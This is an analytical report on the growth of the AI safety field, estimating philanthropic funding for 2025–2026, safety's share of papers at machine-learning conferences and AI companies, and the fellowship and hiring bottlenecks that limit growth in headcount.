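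| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper end of its own plan |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement |
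| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for one grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Part-year totals and estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Manifund describes many of these numbers as best guesses. Published grant lists and running totals for 2026 cover only about $370 million of the $1.85 billion. Three large grants that Coefficient Giving had announced but not entered in its public database raise that to about $610 million, a third of the total. Coefficient Giving adds grants to the database slowly, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* suggested that it might be missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

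Manifund's estimates for Longview, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, show how uncertain a single row can be. In the summer edition, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Manifund thought Longview had already tripled its giving. It estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling the increase shown on Longview's website over the first half of the year. By November it had replaced this estimate with the $200 million target. The overall total hardly changed between the two editions, because Manifund also added Astralis, a fund that pools money from donors in several countries, and raised its figures for other funders.

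The AI safety spending of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is harder to count. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers the safety of AI models as well as biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. As of 1 November it had not published a list of these grants. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its total grants for 2025 at about $41 million. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. These totals cover all the foundation's causes, including medical research, so they do not confirm Manifund's figure of $250 million for AI safety.

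Double-counting matters less. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and the former Long-Term Future Fund is passing most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors share evaluators. If all the money from BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor were already counted in other rows, the total would fall by $68 million, or less than 4 percent. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of SFF's 2026 grants. Subtracting that too would leave about $1.75 billion.

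### A 25 percent projection against the 2026 figures

If Coefficient Giving's commitments had grown by 25 percent a year from $168 million in 2024, they would have reached $263 million in 2026. The actual figure is almost four times as high. Growth of 20 or 30 percent a year would have given $242 million or $284 million, so the choice of rate within the usual range makes little difference. At 25 percent, commitments would have passed $1 billion in about 2032.

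Applying the same test to the whole field requires a 2024 total, which Manifund does not provide. Four of its funders have figures for that year: Coefficient Giving ($168 million), SFF ($41 million), Longview (at most about $30 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($5 million to $6 million). Coefficient Giving also found that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. This implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, which is surprisingly high given that Manifund's funders gave $566 million a year later.

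| Starting point | Starting amount ($ million) | 2026 at 25% growth ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Expected ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | 168 | 263 | over 1,000 | 3.8 |
| Four funders with 2024 figures | 245 | 383 | 1,268 | 3.3 |
| All philanthropy in 2024, from the climate comparison | 450–750 | 703–1,172 | 1,852 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Manifund's funders, 2025 | 566 | 708 | 1,852 | 2.6 |

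The projection is too low on every basis. Even the highest estimate for 2024 implies growth of 57 percent a year. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone exceed the $708 million projected for all funders combined, so the result does not depend on the weakest entries in Manifund's table.

The 25 percent rate originally described growth in headcount, and nobody had shown that funding would grow at the same rate. Headcount grows as organisations find and train staff, while a single foundation can decide to triple its giving. The plans of a few large donors are a better guide to future funding than a fitted curve, though Berger's letter shows that those plans can change within months.

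### What the dollar totals overstate

Much of the money promised in 2026 will pay for work in later years, so payments rise more slowly than commitments and continue after them. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group, covers two years, and other grants cover three. If grantees received every commitment in three equal yearly payments, starting in the year of the promise, the commitments of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would give them about $506 million in 2026, half the amount promised that year. They would also receive $450 million in 2027, even if Coefficient Giving made no new commitments that year.

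The OpenAI Foundation has also paid out much less than it has committed. Manifund cites a September report by the news site Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

Higher costs also absorb part of the increase. Manifund's 2025 total comes to about $515,000 for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's recount. If headcount grew by 25 percent in 2026, the expected funding would be about $1.35 million per person, 2.6 times the 2025 figure. Neither figure is a budget per employee, because companies and governments pay many of the 1,100 and McAleese probably missed others.

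Some of the money will go on pay. Coefficient Giving competes for recruits who could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. It was considering raising its own salaries and expected to help other safety organisations do the same. Some of the money will also go on computing power, which is more than inflation because, unlike a pay rise for existing staff, it lets researchers run experiments they could not run before.

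The totals also mix different scopes. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines two funds, one of which supports work on other catastrophic risks. That total is $58 million more than the funder's own figure for AI safety. Macroscopic's plan to give up to $100 million covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about 86 percent of SFF's $34 million, or $29 million, to AI. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 to 2026 avoid most of these differences in scope, and they show the steepest rise.

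Better records can also look like growth. In August 2026 Manifund launched a grants database that, according to *Announcing Trace*, contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the additional $700 million must be new grants, but the database also gained older grants and more funders. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that do not report their donations are guesses. The database listed $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin listed $40 million.

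### Company and government spending

The philanthropic totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at $32 million for 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). He multiplied the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller Conjecture by salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. This came to about $600,000 a year per person at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, the 85 technical staff in his 2025 recount of three companies would cost $51 million, and the 373 people whom Glass.ai identified at four companies would cost $224 million. Both figures are probably too low for the staff they cover, because pay has risen and company researchers use far more computing power than those at non-profits.

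Companies also announce large contributions in kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes an offer of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, with training and technical help, for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. Nvidia has promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for safety and security research in the UK. The donors set the value of these contributions, and most of OpenAI's offer would protect infrastructure from attack instead of funding research on making AI systems safe. Adding OpenAI's $1 billion to the $1.85 billion would raise the total by more than half but would do little to measure the safety field's resources.

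Governments report their spending in different ways. The UK announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but this was initial funding, not an annual budget. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety research in each of 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. AI Forge, a newer programme run by the foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but Manifund notes that its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the funders in the bulletin. Adding the full amount to the philanthropic total would count some donations twice.

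These research programmes are small compared with the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded in 2026 to Resolution, a new research organisation. Governments contribute more visibly by employing staff. The UK institute and the European AI Office employed 125 of the 1,100 people in McAleese's recount, and their salaries are not included in the funders' totals.

### Dependence on one funder

Todd estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that organisations eligible for its support often received 80 percent of their funding from it. Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could be sentient. Todd guessed that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. In the SFF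 round he worked on, these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as others to win a grant.

Coefficient Giving accepts that this concentration causes problems. Policy groups lose influence if their donors do not suit their audience, so a European institute benefits from European funders and a conservative one from conservative funders. Many grantees also want most of their income to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. A dominant funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its technical grants, and was glad that the much smaller Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been active in that area.

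On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026. Most of that drop comes from two uncertain entries, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, without which the 2026 share would be 71 percent. Other funds also depend partly on Moskovitz, who supplied 46 percent of SFF's main 2026 round and is among the backers of Lightcone Commons. If Good Ventures cut its giving, the field would lose a much larger share of its income than it did when FTX collapsed, since the Future Fund had supplied about 27 percent of the four-funder total for 2022.

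Expected new donors could change this. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL in November 2026, describes Anthropic's stock market debut at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The report also cites an estimate that the wealth created by leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If one-twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would match everything Manifund expects for 2026.

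Very little of this money had reached safety organisations by December. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the giving may go to global health, poverty or animal welfare. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the founders can revoke their pledges and that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, leaving the company worth a little over $1 trillion. A 5 percent stake is worth just over $50 billion at that valuation, compared with $75 billion at $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are mostly OpenAI shares, so a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce how much both the foundation and Anthropic's shareholders could give. Some safety organisations may also refuse the money. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or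 their employees, and Coefficient Giving by default donates its stakes in for-profit AI ventures to a malaria charity to avoid a financial interest in the policies it funds.

The field also has too few grantmakers to spend such sums well, as *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues in announcing a public database of projects that need money.

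## Counting papers: safety's share of AI research

Since 2022, the number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which reject most submissions. A study released in July 2026 examined every paper accepted since 2019 at three of the largest: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

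### Safety papers at three conferences

The researchers gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers and written criteria for sorting them into four classes. The safety class covers risks from the most advanced systems and from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The other three are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

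| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Change in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | +189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | +19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | +55% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | +110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | +266% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | +101% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not comparable |

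From 2019 to 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers grew by about 109 percent a year and the number of all papers by about 29 percent. The safety rate depends on the starting year, and 2019 had only nine safety papers. The rate is 96 percent a year from 2020 and 149 percent from 2022, because much of the growth came in 2024. Most of the 2024 papers date from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The conferences accepted between 20 and 30 percent of submissions throughout, so they did not become much easier to get into.

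The 2026 total leaves out NeurIPS, but the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers, so the 8.3 percent is roughly comparable with earlier years. The share is now growing more slowly. It rose by a factor of 2.7 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 1.4 in 2026. Growth had to slow eventually, because at the average rate for 2019 to 2025 the share would have exceeded 100 percent by 2031.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reached almost the same result by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. It averaged 3.1 percent over those six years, compared with 3.2 percent in the three-conference study. The two studies use similar categories, and 59 percent of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, so their agreement is good evidence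 that the result does not depend on one model's classifications, but weaker evidence that the line between safety and other research is drawn in the right place.

### A much broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts far more papers as AI safety but finds that they make up a smaller share of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 percent of all AI articles. Annual output rose 315 percent over the period, or about 33 percent a year. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole grew 121 percent, or about 17 percent a year. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2 percent of the total.

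ETO's latest data cover 2019 to 2024, and its country figures imply world totals. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Chinese authors contributed to 459,932 AI articles, or 25 percent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles worldwide. Safety's share is therefore about 3 percent.

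The increase from 2 to 3 percent is smaller than it looks, because the first edition's 30,000 safety articles were already 2.5 percent of its 1.2 million total. The editions also differ in method. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes improvements to the data on authors' affiliations, and the number of safety articles with American authors fell from about 13,500 in the previous edition to 11,829.

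ETO finds a lower share than the conference studies mainly because it compares safety papers with a much larger body of research. It counts English-language journal articles, conference papers and preprints from every field that uses AI, including nearly 200,000 on medicine. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish much of the research on large language models, the subject of most current safety work.

ETO and the conference study also define safety differently. ETO includes any research that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. A method for making a credit-scoring model less biased qualifies, as does one that helps a driverless car see in fog. The conference study would put the first under ethics and the second under reliability. ETO leaves out most research on privacy and public policy, and all studies of the safety field itself. The German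 engineering firm Robert Bosch ranks eighth on ETO's list of companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten. The conference study found 585 safety papers for 2019 to 2024, about 1 percent of ETO's total.

ETO's data are more useful for comparing countries. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1 percent of Chinese ones. In the latest figures, the American share is about 4.5 percent and the Chinese share about 1.5 percent. China's annual output of safety articles rose 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States. These counts omit articles published only in Chinese. Much of the growth in this broad kind of safety research is therefore in China, where McAleese's headcount lists very few groups.

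### Forecasting papers from people

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese expected posts and papers to keep pace with the number of researchers because of Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / X^n

Here Y is the number of people who have published X articles, C is the number who have published exactly one, and n is a constant, usually about 2. McAleese found that n = 2.3 best fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. With C = 80, the formula gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. These groups contribute about 80, 32 and 18 posts, and a few prolific authors add more.

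The total number of posts is C × (1 + 2^(1−n) + 3^(1−n) + …). If n stays the same, the sum in brackets does too, so doubling C doubles the total. The forecast therefore assumes that newcomers will publish in the same pattern as the people already there. Lotka's law describes how output is distributed at one time, so it cannot show that the pattern will last.

McAleese originally used Price's law, which holds that half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of contributors. In a field of 100 people, 10 would produce half the work, and in a field of 400, 20 would. If those top contributors each produced a fixed amount, quadrupling the field would double its output. McAleese concluded that exponential growth in researchers would produce linear growth in output. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* pointed out that this was wrong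 because the square root of an exponential is still an exponential, growing at about half the rate.

Another reader objected to Price's law itself. In a 1988 test on 50 sets of publication records, the most prolific authors produced far less than the half of all papers that the law predicts, while Lotka's law fitted such data well. McAleese switched to Lotka's law, and his forecast changed from linear growth to growth in proportion to headcount.

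Even the revised forecast was much too low for conference papers. When *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* was published, the technical headcount was 2.2 times its 2022 level. If safety papers had grown in proportion, they would have risen from 48 in 2022 to about 105 in 2025. The actual number was 744, about seven times as many. McAleese had said that a fivefold rise in researchers by the end of the decade would bring a fivefold rise in posts or papers. Conference papers passed a fivefold rise in 2024, before the headcount had tripled.

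Part of the increase came from the conferences' growth. If safety had kept its 2022 share, it would have had about 118 papers in 2025. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 6.3, came from safety's rising share.

The comparison is also a little unfair to McAleese, who fitted his formula to forum posts. Most Alignment Forum authors were people he had counted, but anyone can submit a paper to a conference. Some of the increase is probably work that safety researchers would once have posted on a blog. The result is weak evidence about whether Lotka's law holds among dedicated safety researchers, but it shows that their number poorly predicts how many safety papers will appear.

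### Papers from outside the field

Most of the new papers come from people with no visible connection to the organised safety field. The July 2026 study searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check each match. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 16 percent of those from 2026 (150 of the 954 whose full text the researchers could retrieve).

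The number of papers without a connection therefore rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for 85 percent of the increase. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. The error could be larger if the list omits important organisations.

Papers by people who aren't counted as safety researchers explain much of the gap between the number of safety papers and the field's headcount. A professor who works mainly on language models may supervise two safety papers a year without being included in the headcount. The same is true of a doctoral student who writes one safety paper and then moves on.

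But papers from the organised field also grew faster than its headcount. They rose from 5 to 150 in seven years, or at least 60 percent a year, since the 2026 count is incomplete. The starting number is small, and a list compiled in 2026 may omit groups that have since closed, which would exaggerate the growth. Collaboration probably contributed too. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers from all years but led only 42 of them, because its researchers often mentor or co-write work led by others. MATS, the mentoring programme, led the most, with 48. AI tools that speed up coding and writing may also have helped, though the study did not measure their effect.

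The field's funders appear in even fewer of the papers than its organisations do. Only 120 papers, about 5 percent of the total, credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. Either most conference research on safety relies on ordinary university and company budgets, or many authors do not mention their grants on the pages the researchers searched.

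The researchers concluded that field-builders should improve the quality and relevance of safety research, not only increase the number of papers and people. That is reasonable if outsiders already produce a lot of useful work. But if most outsiders' papers have little to do with severe risks, the dedicated field is still small, and adding people to it remains as valuable as it appears from the headcounts.

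### What AI companies publish

Companies do not report how they divide their research between safety and capabilities, so several analysts have tried to infer the split from publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety work over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

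The fall at Anthropic may not be real. Finke suggested that the company's product teams had begun to publish more. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on the forum LessWrong noticed that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which the study had not searched. Finke agreed to add it. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because a paper in DeepMind's index is less notable than a post on the front page of OpenAI's website.

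A critic in the same discussion argued that companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, because competitors could use it. They have less reason to withhold safety research, and DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Safety's share of a company's publications may therefore be much higher than its share of the company's work, a problem that affects every study of this kind. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to appear after about six months, but the critic replied that most never do.

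Staff numbers suggest that paper counts overstate safety's share of AI research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that 383 of about 2,500 generative AI papers from five companies, or 15 percent, were on safety and reliability. At six American universities the share was 12 percent. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at less than 5 percent of staff at each of the large AI companies it lists, and Glass.ai's estimate for four companies was about 3 percent. Part of the gap arises because Strauss and colleagues include papers on bias and problems in deployed products, and because many employees do no research. But safety's share of the five companies' papers would be below 15 percent if they published all their capabilities work.

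Companies do not publish all their safety research either. Finke heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that getting permission to publish had become harder, and Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep findings internal. Using a strict definition of safety research, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) found only 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about ten a year from each.

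### Classifier error and relabelling

Each of the large counts uses a program to identify safety research. ETO's *Documentation* gives error rates for its classifier. Human annotators had also labelled as safety about 73 percent of the articles that the classifier did, and the classifier found about 80 percent of the annotators' safety articles. If these rates held throughout, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the true total would be about 51,000 instead of 56,000. But ETO chose part of its test sample for likely relevance to safety, so the rates may not hold across all 1.84 million AI articles. Wrongly labelling just 1 percent of those as safety would add about 18,000 articles to the count. People also disagree about what counts as safety research. When a second group of annotators labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first group 75 percent of the time.

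A constant error rate could not have produced the growth in safety papers at conferences. The model put only 0.3 percent of the 2019 papers in the safety class, so it can't have wrongly included more than that share that year. At the same rate, it would have wrongly included at most about 40 of the 744 papers it classed as safety in 2025.

Relabelling is a more serious concern, because it could have increased over time. As safety became more fashionable, authors had more reason to mention it in their abstracts, and the model classifies papers using only their titles and abstracts. Silva also assigns classes partly by the systems a paper studies, reserving safety for highly capable systems and putting the robustness of narrower models under reliability. A researcher who spent 2020 finding images that fool a classifier and 2025 finding prompts that fool a chatbot would have moved from reliability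 to safety while using much the same skills. The later paper is more relevant to advanced AI, but it does not mean another person has joined the field.

ETO's broad definition is less sensitive to this because it already includes robustness, explainability and bias. Safety papers at the three conferences grew by 83 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, while ETO's count grew by about 33 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. One would expect this difference if many researchers had moved from neighbouring topics into safety in the narrow sense.

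Silva sees the boundary as also a political choice. Harms that directly affect society are mentioned in 11 percent of the safety papers, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva argues that defining safety around catastrophic risk makes racism a bias issue rather than a safety issue. Someone who accepts that argument would want a broader count, which would show slower growth in safety research.

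### How many papers bear on severe risks

None of these counts measures how much a paper helps prevent severe harm. The July 2026 study scored how central safety was to each paper, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still address a minor problem. The researchers also considered scoring relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

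*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by starting from about 350 and following citations. The database misses much of the work that safety researchers publish on websites and forums. Its creator thinks most of the papers are not substantive, because academics build careers on novel papers that other academics cite, whether or not the work makes AI safer. This is an impression, without a count, from someone who had been in the field for about a month. But the incentive is real, and it is strongest for university researchers, who probably wrote many of the papers from outside the organised field.

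## Training and hiring: what limits growth in headcount

Interest in AI safety careers is growing much faster than the number of people employed in them. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd gave growth rates for MATS, the mentoring programme he helps run. Applications to be a mentor were growing 2.2x a year, and applications to be a fellow (a trainee) were growing 1.8x. What Kidd called "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25x, in the middle of the usual range for headcount projections.

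| Quantity | Annual growth | Doubling time | Multiple after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor applications | 2.2x | 11 months | 52 |
| Fellow applications | 1.8x | 14 months | 19 |
| Deployed researchers | 1.25x | 3.1 years | 3.1 |

If these rates continued for five years, MATS would have about six times as many fellow applications per deployed researcher as at the start. They probably won't continue, because the supply of interested people is finite and applications already seem to have slowed.

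### From application to fellowship

Most newcomers to technical safety research start with a fellowship. MATS gives each fellow a mentor, a stipend and a computing budget for about three months. Applicants need to have already done some research to have a realistic chance, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with Kidd.

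MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7 percent. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the selection process. MATS used a language model to remove 212 people who clearly fell short, then used language models to score the others on qualities such as research skill and technical ability, which removed another 1,187. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors, who put 189 of them on their ranked lists. A third of those 189 ended up on a waiting list, so mentors had ranked 50 percent more people than received offers.

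Applying takes a lot of work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one person who applied to the previous cohort, spent 22 hours on forms, a coding test and a work test, and got no offer.

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 cohort had roughly 100 places, which implies about 2,300 applicants, slightly more than applied a year later. Fellow applications to the summer cohort therefore seem to have stopped growing, although MATS now runs more cohorts a year and some people may have applied to a different one.

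Other programmes are just as selective. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, accepts about 3 percent of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent. In a spring 2026 review of published material on hiring, Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent. Many also take fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places only partly explains the low acceptance rates. Zurek thinks programmes lose good candidates through hurried reviews, and notes that even the best selection methods only moderately predict job performance.

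### From fellowship to job

MATS has the best reported placement record. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, reports that 80 percent of pre-2025 fellows still work in AI alignment and 10 percent have co-founded organisations. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* puts the share working in alignment at 75 percent for all alumni. The lower figure includes people who finished more recently, so it does not necessarily mean that placement has worsened.

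Some people work on AI safety without having a job in the field. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI systems, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Fellows can also apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS accepts over 80 percent. This funding keeps them working on safety before an employer has hired them.

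Employers hire cautiously even when they have money. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. Some of the largest organisations could supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

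A fellowship helps because it gives the fellow a mentor who can vouch for them. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more successful than average. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

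There are few advertised openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the recruitment systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6 percent were open to early-career applicants, while 46 percent had senior titles. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority, so some may have suited people leaving a fellowship. The sample is small, and organisations fill many jobs without advertising them. But even if the nearly 120 organisations in McAleese's recount had advertised clearly marked early-career roles at the same rate as these eight, the whole field would have had only about 60 that day.

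### How many fellows the field can absorb

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted in the entire field. The table shows what share of these fellows would have to join the field for it to grow by 20 or 30 percent, if nobody left and nobody joined by another route. The last row uses 3,000 for the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimates.

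| Starting size of the field | Gain at 20% growth | Share of fellows | Gain at 30% growth | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 604 (technical only) | 121 | 5–6% | 181 | 7–9% |
| 1,100 (whole field) | 220 | 9–11% | 330 | 13–17% |
| 3,000 (whole field, higher estimate) | 600 | 24–30% | 900 | 36–45% |

A field of 1,100 people would grow by more than 30 percent if more than 13 to 17 percent of the fellows found lasting jobs. If a tenth of existing staff left each year, the share needed would be 18 to 22 percent. MATS plans at least three cohorts a year with more than 100 fellows in each. If three-quarters of 300 fellows stayed in the field, they would add 225 people, enough on their own for 20 percent growth.

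The field would more than double in a year if every programme matched MATS's record, but that seems unlikely. Zurek found another estimate of around 80 percent, covering several technical and governance fellowships, but advises caution because the person who compiled it had reasons to doubt it. She expects short and remote programmes to do worse. The total also counts some people more than once. Of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, 139 had taken part in at least one other, 72 of them afterwards. Other fellows return to a degree or to their old job.

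It is also possible that the field is growing faster than 30 percent and nobody has measured it. The latest full headcount dates from September 2025, before any of these fellows finished.

### How a shortage of supervisors slows growth

A simple model shows how the number of qualified applicants can grow exponentially while hiring hardly changes. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of whom can supervise. Each supervisor takes on one recruit a year, and a quarter of recruits become supervisors after three years. Nobody leaves, and none of the other 80 original researchers ever supervises. The field has 100 qualified applicants in the first year, and that number multiplies by 1.8 each year.

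| Year | Applicants | Supervisors | Recruits | Researchers at year end | Growth | Applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 17% | 11% |
| 3 | 324 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 14% | 6% |
| 4 | 583 | 25 | 25 | 185 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 30 | 30 | 215 | 16% | 3% |

Growth is linear for the first three years because the number of supervisors is fixed. It picks up when the first recruits begin to supervise. If M(t) is the number of supervisors in year t, k the number of recruits each takes on per year, and q the share of recruits who become supervisors after d years, then

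M(t) = M(t − 1) + q × k × M(t − d)

With the numbers above, growth eventually settles at about 18 percent a year. The formula doesn't include the number of applicants, so once there are enough of them, more applicants only lower the acceptance rate. Long-run growth would be about 30 percent if each supervisor could take on two recruits, or if the share of recruits who become supervisors doubled. Training supervisors in two years instead of three would raise growth only to 21 percent.

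The model leaves out experienced people who arrive from other fields, the quickest source of new supervisors. The model also fits employers better than it fits MATS. Mentor applications were the fastest-growing of Kidd's three figures, and MATS accepted only 27 percent of them for winter 2026, down from 100 percent in summer 2022. MATS does not consider all the applicants good enough, but many researchers are evidently willing to mentor a fellow or two for three months, which is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee all year.

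### Which senior people are missing

Research managers are especially hard to find, according to Zurek. They help researchers plan projects and stay on schedule, and they do not have to be outstanding researchers themselves. In the model, they would raise k, the number of recruits each senior researcher can take on. Teichman's interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, which would make supervision by experienced people even more valuable.

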